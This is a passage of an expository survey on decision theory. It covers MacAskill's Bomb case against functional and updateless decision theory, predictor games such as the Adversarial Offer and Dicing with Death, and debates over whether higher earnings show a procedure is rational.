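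The philosopher William MacAskill turns this kind of problem into an objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs her $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that would burn her slowly to death if she took it. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It explained in a note that it had expected this and had placed the bomb. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and knows that nobody will ever predict her behaviour again.

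Right costs $100 whatever the predictor expected, so it carries no risk. Causal and evidential reasoners both take it. According to MacAskill, an agent who follows FDT takes Left.

To see why, suppose that the simulation was shown the same bomb and the same note. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* restates the case in this way. Let B be the amount in dollars that would be as bad for her as burning to death. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees the bomb, the predictor almost always expects that and leaves Left empty. She dies only if it errs. If her policy is to take Right when she sees the bomb, she almost always sees it and pays. So the scores are

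Left: −B / 10²⁴

Right: −100, very nearly

and Left scores higher unless B is more than about 10²⁶ dollars. If B is $10 million, the predictor does not need to be nearly as good as MacAskill makes it, since Left scores higher whenever its error rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

Once she has seen the bomb and believes it is real, Left scores −B and Right scores −100. FDT and UDT do not use these scores, for the same reason they have her leave the $1,000 beside the full box.

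### Why critics think this refutes FDT

MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. In Bomb, she knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so by this principle she should take Right. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of such facts by saying that a similar principle for someone who is almost certain would work just as well.

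Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are visibly full, and paying Omega after the coin has landed tails. Anyone who accepts the updateless answer in those cases has therefore already rejected the principle, but rejecting it in Bomb leads to a much greater loss.

Schwarz doesn't discuss Bomb in *On Functional Decision Theory*, but he calls FDT's advice "insane" in similar cases, including the one with two full boxes. The agent can see the million, and FDT requires her to act as if what she sees were irrelevant. Schwarz thinks how she came to face a choice generally has no bearing on what she should choose.

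Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares talk about alternatives. Suppose the second transparent box is empty. It is natural to say that the agent would get an empty box if she took only that one, but Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though she would get a million. Similarly, the policy of taking Left despite the bomb scores well because of possibilities in which there is no bomb. Schwarz recommends that they ask what would be the case if FDT gave a certain output, instead of making claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act. That describes their theory more accurately, but it also makes clear that someone looking at the bomb would not benefit from taking Left.

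### The rarity of the bomb

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that someone who takes Left will almost never see the bomb, while someone who takes Right when she sees it pays $100 nearly every time. One of Schwarz's readers went further, arguing that with a perfect predictor, the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible, except where someone sets out to punish agents for using FDT. Schwarz answered that his predictors can make mistakes. MacAskill's can too, so the reply shows only that the bad outcome is improbable, not that it is impossible.

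The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* that the rarity of the bomb doesn't matter because the agent is already looking at it. When defenders answer that she benefits from being disposed to take Left, he replies that she has nothing further to gain when she chooses.

He adds a case in which the cost is common. A predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and simulates a certain person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg. It wakes her only if it expects her to do so, and it is right 99.9% of the time. Let W be the value to her of waking and L the cost of cutting off her leg. The scores are

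cut off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)

keep the leg: 0.001 × W

so FDT has her cut off her leg if waking is worth even slightly more to her than keeping it. Someone with this policy almost always wakes up, and then always pays the price. Defenders can't say that she will almost never have to do it. They have to say that the policy is worth its price even though she pays after she has received the benefit, as they say about the hitchhiker. The leg case is therefore a better test of their view than Bomb, where the tiny probability of death can make the advice look safer than the principle behind it.

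### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor showed the simulation, and a commenter on his post pointed out that this can change the answer. Suppose the simulation saw no bomb. It would take Left, since Left would be free and harmless, so the predictor would leave out the bomb unless it made an error. What the agent would do on seeing a bomb then has no effect on whether there is one. It matters only if the predictor makes an error, which is rare, and in that case she loses B by taking Left or $100 by taking Right. UDT therefore recommends Right, as CDT does.

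If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent may wonder whether she is the simulation. The commenter noted that someone who cares only about herself would still take Right, because if she is a simulation that is about to end, her choice makes no difference to her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, since it assigns value to complete histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought this could be a problem for people who use UDT but not for designers of an AI, who have no reason to make it selfish in this way.

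Now suppose that the agent wants the original to do well and thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation. This calculation is not in MacAskill's post. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the original $100. If she is the original, it kills her. So the causal advantage of Left is

½ × 100 − ½ × (B − 100) = 100 − ½B

and a causal reasoner takes Right. In Newcomb's problem, the same uncertainty was enough to make her take one box, because there the simulation's choice was worth a million dollars and the original risked only a thousand.

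An evidential reasoner with the same uncertainty about whether she is the original or the simulation takes Left. Her taking Left is evidence that her counterpart does too. If both take Left, the original almost certainly has no bomb in front of her, so the person who sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation. MacAskill's claim that EDT recommends Right is correct if the agent is sure that she is the original.

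### The act or the policy

In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski defends the updateless answer by asking how an agent comes to be in front of the bomb. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure for putting agents into it, which he calls the "construction". In his view, agents should be judged by how well they do under the whole construction, including the outcomes that did not happen. MacAskill's description of Bomb refers to such outcomes, since it gives the predictor's error rate and explains when the predictor would have put no bomb in Left.

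MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that, judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to choose whichever she turns out to like, so she chooses hummus. This reply works for the sandwiches because her policy can depend on what she tastes and nobody has set the payoffs by predicting that policy. But it doesn't resolve Bomb, where the best policy requires the agent to ignore what she has learned about the box.

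Both sides can accept all the calculations. A causal reasoner who could bind herself to taking Left before the prediction would do so, and an updateless agent can agree, after seeing the bomb, that Right would leave her better off. The two sides disagree about whether a good policy makes the act it prescribes rational. MacAskill thinks one should assess acts and dispositions separately, so taking Left could be an irrational act that results from a disposition it was rational to have. Defenders of UDT assess the policy and judge the act by whether it follows that policy. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

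*pragmatic fdt and predictors as game theory 1* sketches a more precise version of FDT, meant to avoid the problems MacAskill and Schwarz found. Greater precision would help decide which predictors run the agent's algorithm, but MacAskill holds that any form of FDT will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

In practice, an updateless agent might take Right anyway, because her prior should allow for the description of the predictor being wrong. Let d be her prior probability that the bomb will be in Left whatever her policy is. Taking Left costs her about dB in expectation, compared with $100 for taking Right. If B is $10 million, she takes Left only if d is below 1 in 100,000. Few people could be that sure of a long-dead predictor's methods, and anyone less sure pays the $100 under all four procedures.

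## Safe options against a hostile predictor

In Cavalcanti's game, Alice gets rich because the maker of the boxes predicts her correctly. Philosophers have also devised games in which a correct prediction causes the agent to lose money or die. In these games, an agent who expects the prediction to be right has a reason to take the safe option, but a causal reasoner often refuses it.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

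Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller has two closed boxes priced at $1 each. A customer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy. She knows this, and both believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75. She has no way of choosing at random that he can't foresee.

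| | He expected box 1 | He expected box 2 | He expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying nothing is the risk-free option. If she buys a box, it is full only if the seller made a mistake, so the evidential score of either box is

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

and an evidential reasoner keeps her dollar.

For the causal scores, let p₁ be her probability that he expected her to buy box 1, and p₂ her probability that he expected box 2. Then

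CEU(box 1) = 3(1 − p₁) − 1 = 2 − 3p₁

CEU(box 2) = 3(1 − p₂) − 1 = 2 − 3p₂

Since p₁ and p₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is no greater than ½. The corresponding box has a causal score of at least 50 cents, so she buys it and loses 25 cents on average.

As soon as she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents. She could have foreseen that she would change her mind. In the variant with a million closed boxes, a causal reasoner could believe that each box was almost certainly empty, because only one held the money. In this game at most one box is empty, so she can't think that both are bad buys.

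The seller doesn't need to be especially good at predicting. With $3 in the boxes, he makes money if he is right more than two-thirds of the time. If he is right only 55% of the time, he can still make money by putting in $2.10 instead. A causal reasoner still expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but she loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game with a similar structure, to show that people are predictable enough for this. Over about 2.2 million rounds, the program had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost.

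### Whether the seller modelled her

Oesterheld and Conitzer think that the theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, including functional decision theory (FDT), also recommend declining the offer. Whether FDT does so depends on how the seller makes his predictions. If he ran a copy of a customer who follows FDT, he probably left box 1 empty if her algorithm outputs "buy box 1". Buying it therefore has an expected value of −$0.25, so she buys nothing. If he measured her brain volume instead, she treats his prediction as fixed, as a causal reasoner does, and buys a box.

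The calculations in the rest of this passage are not in their paper. Let m be her probability that the forecast depends on her algorithm. Suppose that otherwise she thinks he is equally likely to have expected either box. Buying then scores

0.75m + 1.5(1 − m) − 1 = 0.5 − 0.75m

so she declines only if m is above two-thirds. In the marble game, an m of 0.001 was enough to make her play. Whether a rough model of her counts as running her algorithm made little difference there, but here it can easily decide the matter.

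An updateless customer also buys nothing if the seller predicted her choice by modelling her. If he predicted it from a hidden trait, she buys nothing only if she conditions on her policy.

Self-knowledge can make the offer profitable for her. Suppose she learns that the seller relied on her old habit of picking the left-hand box, so that the probability that he predicted she would take it is 0.75, whatever she does today. The right-hand box is then full with a probability of at least 0.75. Buying it is worth at least $1.25, so she buys it under every procedure.

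### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the story so that the causal reasoner loses money for certain. The seller predicts her choice on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. She could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But on Monday she knows that she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and she expects to lose 25 cents on that purchase, so she pays the 20 cents.

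An evidential reasoner who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too, because the trouble comes from the choice she would make by following it.

A causalist can answer that an agent may have good reason to evaluate an act differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she would commit herself to taking one box only before the predictor examines her. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such reason arises between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made his prediction by Monday and the only change is that a future choice has become a present one.

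A causal decision theorist could instead follow the plan she would have committed to on Monday. Under this rule she would no longer pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers leaves her better off whatever is in the boxes. She would still buy a box if she met the Adversarial Offer on its own. The rule also has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces the boxes on Saturday. On one reading of the rule, she takes one box, because she would have committed to that on Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, she has no earlier decision at which to plan, so she takes both boxes.

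Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider an agent who uses several sets of probabilities and scores each act by its lowest expected payoff across them. For each box, some set makes it likely that the box is empty, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every set.

### The envelope

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's *Frustrater* (2019) has a safe option with a positive payoff. As Borchert and Spencer describe it in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, the agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all of it in B if it expected her to take A, all of it in A if it expected her to take B, and $50 in each if it expected her to take the envelope.

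The causal scores of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box scores $50 or more, and a causal reasoner never takes the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential reasoner values each box at no more than $10 and takes the envelope. Functional and updateless reasoners do the same if the predictor modelled them. Suppose a functional reasoner assigns probability m to the forecast depending on her algorithm, and thinks the boxes equally promising if it doesn't. Each box then scores at most 50 − 40m dollars, and she takes the envelope if m is above one quarter.

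In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon argues that the envelope attracts people because they dislike risk. Many people would rather have $40 than an even chance of $100, and causalists can either build that attitude into their theory or dismiss it as irrational. But an evidential reasoner who doesn't mind risk also takes the envelope, because she thinks her chance of getting $100 is far below one half. Borchert and Spencer also claim that the envelope is just as attractive when the boxes hold $200 between them. If they are right, risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, since an even chance of $200 should tempt some people who would turn down an even chance of $100.

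Borchert and Spencer focus on people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. They combine the two problems. The boxes now hold $200, and the agent may also pay $20 for the envelope. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expects her to pay. Someone with both intuitions should presumably take the envelope without paying.

With perfect predictors, the evidential score is $60 for paying, $40 for taking the envelope free and nothing for a box. On the causal score, paying is $20 worse than taking the envelope free, and one of the boxes is at least $60 better than taking it free. If an agent gives the evidential score a weight of α and the causal score a weight of 1 − α, paying beats taking the envelope free when α is above 0.5, and a box beats it when α is below 0.6. Every α meets at least one of these conditions, so taking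 the envelope free never has the highest combined score.

A functional reasoner pays the $20 if both predictors modelled her. She avoids the boxes because a predictor that correctly predicted which box she would take would have left out that box's share of the $200. She pays because a predictor that correctly predicted her payment would have added $40 to the envelope.

### A free thousand dollars

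In Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, the agent can take the safe money and still get a box. One of two boxes, A and B, holds $1,000,000. She can take A now, take B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. The organisers have already used a brain scan to predict which box she will end up with, and have put the million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 affects neither her eventual choice nor the contents of the boxes, and gives her no evidence about either.

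Suppose the scan is right 99% of the time. An evidential reasoner values either box at $10,000 and the delay at $11,000, so she accepts the $1,000. For a causal reasoner, let q be her probability that the million is in box A. Then

CEU(A now) = 1,000,000q

CEU(B now) = 1,000,000(1 − q)

CEU($1,000, then choose) = 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

One of the first two is at least $500,000, so she turns down the $1,000. Ahmed shows that she does this whenever the scan's accuracy is above 0.501.

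A natural objection is that accepting the money won't change her beliefs about the boxes, so if she prefers B now, she will still prefer B in five minutes and will have an extra $1,000. Ahmed replies that "B and the $1,000" is not one of her present options. If she takes the money, she can only leave the choice to her later self. CDT ignores what a present choice would indicate about the boxes because it treats that choice as hers to make, but it treats a later choice as an event to predict, and she predicts that she will pick the empty box.

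An agent who compares whole policies avoids this. Wherever the million is, "take the $1,000, then take box A" pays $1,000 more than "take box A now", and the same is true of box B. An updateless agent therefore accepts the money whether the scan modelled her or detected some trait. FDT also accepts it if the scan modelled her algorithm.

Two-boxers complain that one-boxers leave a free $1,000 behind. As Ahmed points out, their own theory turns down a free $1,000 here.

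### The psychopath button

In the psychopath button, a case Andy Egan published in 2007 that involves no predictor, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but would much rather live alongside them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. The safe option is not to press it.

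For illustration, let pressing be worth 1 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and let leaving it alone be worth 0. If q is his probability that he is a psychopath, pressing has a causal score of 1 − 101q. With q at 0.001, it scores about 0.9, so he presses. If 95% of people who press are psychopaths, the evidential score is

0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.95

and an evidential Paul leaves the button alone.

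FDT's recommendation depends on what a psychopath is. If psychopathy is a way of deciding, setting the output of the agent's algorithm to "press" also makes him a psychopath in the model, so he refrains. If it is a trait that merely accompanies pressing, like Fred's gene, he evaluates the acts as a causal reasoner does.

*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) defends CDT against the objection that it recommends an act here that almost certainly results in the agent's death. Schwarz points out that a causal Paul can't decide to press, since the decision would convince him that he is a psychopath. Nor can he decide to refrain, because he would then be confident that he isn't one and would want to press. Schwarz considers the view that he should remain undecided.

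Suppose that such a Paul's beliefs change as he deliberates, and that 0.1% of people who refrain are psychopaths. He stops deliberating when the two acts have equal scores, which happens when q is 1/101 and his probability of pressing is about 0.9%. By then he is almost sure that he won't press, which is much more sensible than the original verdict. But he has no causal reason against pressing, and if he did press, he would almost certainly die.

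Bales (2020) argues that whether Egan's objection works depends on what counts as an option, and that the objection fails on one account of options combined with a popular view of intentions. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that Egan's examples added nothing to the case against CDT, because anyone who could accept CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem could also accept its answers to Egan's examples.

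### Buying a coin from a merchant

Four years later, Ahmed published his own case with a hostile predictor in "Dicing with Death". It builds on a story by Gibbard and Harper in which Death tells someone in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down where he will be, either Damascus or Aleppo, and he is very good at predicting where people will go. If she goes to the other city, she lives. Ahmed adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to choose the city for her. Death may foresee that she will use the coin, but not how it will land.

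Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the numbers. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee f, and let d be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. The causal scores are

Aleppo: 10d

Damascus: 10(1 − d)

coin: 5 − f

A causal reasoner always scores at least one of Aleppo and Damascus at 5 or more, so she never pays for the coin. An evidential reasoner gives herself almost no chance of surviving in a city she has chosen, so she would pay almost any fee below 5. Functional and updateless reasoners also buy the coin if Death modelled them. The coin is less safe than the envelope because its buyer may still die, but her chance of dying is one half whatever Death predicted.

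James Joyce defends refusing to pay for the coin by supposing that the agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. She then estimates that she has an even chance of survival whether she picks a city herself or uses the coin. According to *Frustration and Delay*, he concludes that paying for the coin would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have". Ahmed replies that this can't excuse turning down the free $1,000. On Joyce's reasoning, the boxes will be just as good a gamble in five minutes as now, so the agent should take the $1,000 first.

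### Where deliberation ends

Joyce's supposition comes from deliberational CDT. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent values her life at $1,000, and going to Aleppo costs $1. If she begins 90% sure that she will stay, staying scores 100 and leaving scores 899, so she leans towards leaving. Her beliefs settle when her probability of staying is 0.5005, where staying and leaving score equally. If Death is a perfect predictor, she dies whichever city she chooses.

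Lu shows that, with the merchant present, the agent's beliefs about what she will do settle at one half for each city and zero for the coin. He then asks how Death could know where she will go if she can't tell herself. Death might use statistics about her past behaviour, but she has never faced this choice. Death might instead simulate her reasoning, but the simulation would only show someone evenly divided between the cities. Lu suspects that the problem is incoherent unless Death's success can be explained some other way.

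This is a fair demand, but simulation is a better explanation than Lu allows. The chooser has to break the tie by some process, and a copy of her that includes that process will break it the same way. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls such a process pseudo-random, because she can detect no pattern in it although Death knows the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is a computer program whose source code the seller has. Death also doesn't have to be nearly perfect. If he is right 70% of the time, choosing a city is worth 3 to an evidential reasoner, so she would pay up to 2 for the coin.

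Lu also argues that people want the coin because they confuse two situations, which he illustrates with penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar. She should use it, because it deprives him of the information he relies on. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction as she steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now leave her with a scar and no benefit. An evidential reasoner disagrees, because kickers who choose a side still score 1% of the time, while those who use the gadget can expect to score about half the time. The example states the causal view clearly but doesn't give an evidential reasoner a reason to accept it.

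### Ratifiable acts

An act is *ratifiable* if CDT still ranks it highest once the agent is sure she will perform it. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. In the marble game, going home is ratifiable, and so is playing a list Alice has settled on. Some causalists hold that a rational choice must be ratifiable.

This doesn't help with the Adversarial Offer. If the customer is sure she will buy one box, she expects to find $3 in the other. If she is sure she will buy nothing, she thinks both boxes are probably full and wants to buy one. So none of her three acts is ratifiable. Plommer recounts that Gibbard and Harper already knew of problems without a ratifiable act and thought the problems were odd, rather than the theory. Plommer objects that this is little use to someone who has to choose.

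If the customer has a coin that the seller can't predict, buying a box at random is ratifiable. At least one of the boxes is full, so she gains 50 cents or more on average. An evidential reasoner would use the coin too. In the Frustrater, choosing a box by coin toss is worth $50 on average whatever the predictor did, so an evidential reasoner who doesn't mind risk would no longer take the envelope. But in the marble game, Alice would lose the million if she chose her presses by coin tosses that the maker can't foresee.

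Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a seller who can't predict how the coin will land may still predict that she will toss it. If he leaves both boxes empty when he expects her to choose at random, no act is ratifiable, including tossing the coin. A causal reasoner might then buy nothing because she suspects both boxes are empty. If he instead watches her and empties the boxes only when he sees her toss a coin, tossing it causes a loss, so she goes back to choosing a box directly and loses money on average as before.

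### Which way the prediction cuts

Agents who expect to be predicted correctly take the safe option when a correct prediction would hurt them and refuse it when a correct prediction would help them. So an evidential reasoner chooses the million in the marble game and buys nothing from the seller. A functional or updateless reasoner does the same if the predictor modelled her. Likewise, in Bomb, a correct prediction that the agent will take Left keeps the bomb out of that box, so an updateless agent refuses the safe box.

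A causal reasoner tends to do the opposite, because of how many options she has and how many of them would turn out well. In the marble game, only a tiny share of the possible lists would win, so unless she favours a particular list, she expects any list she tries to lose. In the hostile games with two boxes or two cities, at least one of the two options must look good to her.

The table assumes that the predictor modelled the agent, that the agent has no free coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, and that Alice has no favourite list. In the button case, it also assumes that psychopathy is a way of deciding.

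| Problem | Safe option | EDT | CDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble boxes | Go home with $1,000 | Refuse it | Take it | Refuse it |
| Adversarial Offer | Buy nothing | Take it | Refuse it | Take it |
| Frustrater | Envelope with $40 | Take it | Refuse it | Take it |
| Frustration and Delay | $1,000 before choosing a box | Take it | Refuse it | Take it |
| Psychopath button | Leave it alone | Take it | Refuse it at first, then undecided | Take it |
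| Dicing with Death | Pay for the coin | Take it | Refuse it | Take it |

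## Whether earning more shows that a procedure is right

In most of these games, anyone who knows the rules can predict which procedure will leave its followers richer. One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and many philosophers think this shows that two-boxers choose badly. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, notes that Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* discusses no other argument for taking one box at any length. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. In outline:

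1. People who take one box earn more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. Their argument also applies to the marble boxes, where people who play win the million more than 99.9% of the time and people who decline get $1,000. The causal Alice has watched the show, so she can accept every step up to the fourth, but she denies that the fourth step makes it rational to play.

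One-boxers had for years taunted two-boxers by asking why, if they were so smart, they weren't rich. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The two-boxers' opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so they never had a choice between a million and a thousand.

Alice can't use this reply without changing it. Unless the maker's guesses were very lopsided, some list of presses would have won the million from the boxes she leaves behind when she goes home with her $1,000. She has to say instead that players find guesses that suit the list they are about to press, while she could have hit on a winning list only by luck.

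Lewis had hoped to show that a good enough predictor can make any kind of rationality expensive, so that one-boxers would have to accept his reply, but he found that this doesn't work against evidential reasoners. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million for people he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. If taking one box raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, EDT favours it and taking both is irrational. The million then goes to people who take both, so taking one box lowers the probability. If taking one box raises the probability by less than 0.001, it is the irrational choice. The million then goes to one-boxers, so taking one box raises the probability to nearly 1. If the difference is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million and the difference is zero. Each case contradicts itself, so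 no such predictor is possible.

Therefore, unlike a two-boxer, an evidential reasoner can't know as she chooses that a large reward goes with the other act. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently think that earning less proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

### Blue eyes

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells tries to break the standoff in favour of CDT. He points out that one can't defend one-boxing just by citing its higher expected return, because that return is the evidential score, and causal reasoners deny that this score measures rationality. The argument for one-boxing works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers are richer because EDT gives them good advice.

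Wells's counterexample is a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer looks at the agent's eyes and puts $1 million in the opaque box if they are blue. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue grows rich because her eyes are blue, even though she forgoes $1,000 each time. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have, that property explains who gets a full box. He holds that earnings are a sign of rationality only when the people being compared had an equal opportunity to succeed.

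The comparison with eye colour is convincing if the predictor relies on a trait. It is weaker if the predictor runs the agent's reasoning, because the opportunity then depends on the result of that reasoning, which a functional reasoner thinks she settles by choosing. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) offers two-boxers a different argument. In its debate between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that rational people are the ones who create wealth in the long run, whether or not they end up with the most. By that measure Green presumably does better than Blue, since she adds $1,000 to whatever the observer left her.

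### Paying not to see a light

Wells then describes a game in which everyone has the same opportunity and evidential reasoners still earn less. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gains her nothing extra. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and he controls a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take the box for free. He leaves it off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. She may look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

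With a perfect predictor, the evidential scores are:

| What she has seen | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Once she has seen the light, paying for the box looks better to her whether the light is on or off. If it is on, for example, paying shows that the predictor expected her to pay, and in that case only a box with the cheque could have the light on. Before looking, she knows she would pay and wants to avoid that, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free. On average she loses $1,000 a month. A causal reasoner looks, takes the box for free in either case, and gains an average of $1,000 a month. Wells gives up EDT for this reason.

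An evidential reasoner who could bind herself to taking the box for free would not need to spend the $2,000. Wells answers that causal reasoners can't bind themselves either and still do better. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objected in 2020 that the two reasoners start in different situations, because each knows which theory she will follow at the second stage. Weatherson replies that this objection would also undermine the original argument, since in Newcomb's problem the causal reasoner expects an empty box and the evidential reasoner a full one.

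That seems right, but the game doesn't vindicate CDT as a whole. In the Adversarial Offer, the causal reasoner paid to avoid a later choice. In Wells's game, an updateless agent does as well as the causal reasoner. Paying for the box never changes what the coin put in it. From the prior, her best policy is therefore to look at the light, which saves the $2,000, and take the box for free whatever the light shows.

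### A payoff that neither theory considers

Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's complaint. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She publicly says "Up" or "Down", and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. He wants to guess correctly, and he has already predicted, almost without error, what she would say after each result. If he expects the same word either way, or if her word surprises him, he tosses his own coin to make the guess. Her payoffs are:

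| Coin | She says | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everybody says "Up". After tails, an evidential reasoner compares the two cases in which the demon predicted her correctly. If she says "Up", the demon has learned nothing and tosses his coin, so she expects 34. If she says "Down", he knows the coin landed tails, and she gets 44. So she says "Down" and averages 42 over many games.

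Causal theorists disagree about what to do after tails, because which word pays more depends on what the demon predicted. If he predicted "Up", she gets 34 for "Up" and 22 for "Down". If he predicted "Down", she gets 40 for "Up" and 44 for "Down". Under Lewis's formula, she says "Up" if she thinks there is more than a one in four chance that he predicted it. Under a causal theory that Gallow published in 2020, she adds up the payoffs for each word, gets 74 for "Up" and 66 for "Down", and always says "Up". The demon then never learns anything from her, so the four payoffs for "Up" are equally likely and she averages 127.

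So an argument from earnings would favour Gallow's theory here and EDT in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson shows that even this result is somewhat accidental. If the 400 is replaced with x, Gallow's chooser averages (108 + x)/4, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. But x is a payoff after heads, where the two theories agree, and it doesn't affect what either recommends after tails, where they differ. Weatherson concludes that evidential reasoners can't coherently appeal to earnings, because their theory evaluates choices only by what can still happen, while the argument depends on which theory would have been best to adopt at the start.

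He leaves open whether people who reject that restriction, such as functional decision theorists, can use the argument. An updateless agent does take x into account. She compares policies from the prior, so she always says "Up" if x is above 60 and says "Down" after tails if x is below 60. She therefore earns the larger average in both cases.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad procedures. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who gives money only to people who follow it. Nobody should adopt the theory for that reason. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds to whether people take one box, however they reach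 that decision. They think FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, and they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it does worse.

The verdict on Newcomb's problem is the opposite under Wells's standard, because some people face a full box and others an empty one. The two standards differ over whether the prediction is part of the agent's circumstances or something her choice settles. Causal and functional reasoners already disagree about that, so neither can use a standard of fairness to win the argument without assuming the answer.

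Newcomb's Revenge raises another difficulty, because Schwarz's demon rewards people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had already set aside a case of this kind as unfair, because it punishes people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference between his case and the original, since the original predictor also favours people with a particular disposition, namely to take only one box.

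The two cases differ because an agent in Newcomb's problem can get the million by predictably doing what the predictor rewards, whereas nothing she does in front of the demon would help her. But this difference depends on where we draw the line between problems. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she meets Newcomb's predictor or the demon, and we count the toss and both possible meetings as one problem. Her payoffs then depend only on her behaviour within that problem. At even odds, an updateless agent plans to take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, and she no longer does badly against the demon. Yudkowsky and Soares count a similar case as a single problem. When both boxes are transparent, what she gets depends on what she would do on seeing a full box, even if the box she sees is empty.

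A mathematical definition might help. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies problems in which an agent chooses a policy π₀ and each predictor or copy j follows a policy

πⱼ = Fⱼ(π₀)

where Fⱼ is a fixed function. If Fⱼ returns π₀ unchanged, j is in effect a copy of her. Two agents with the same policy get the same treatment, however they arrived at it, which excludes the predictor who rewards alphabetical decision theory.

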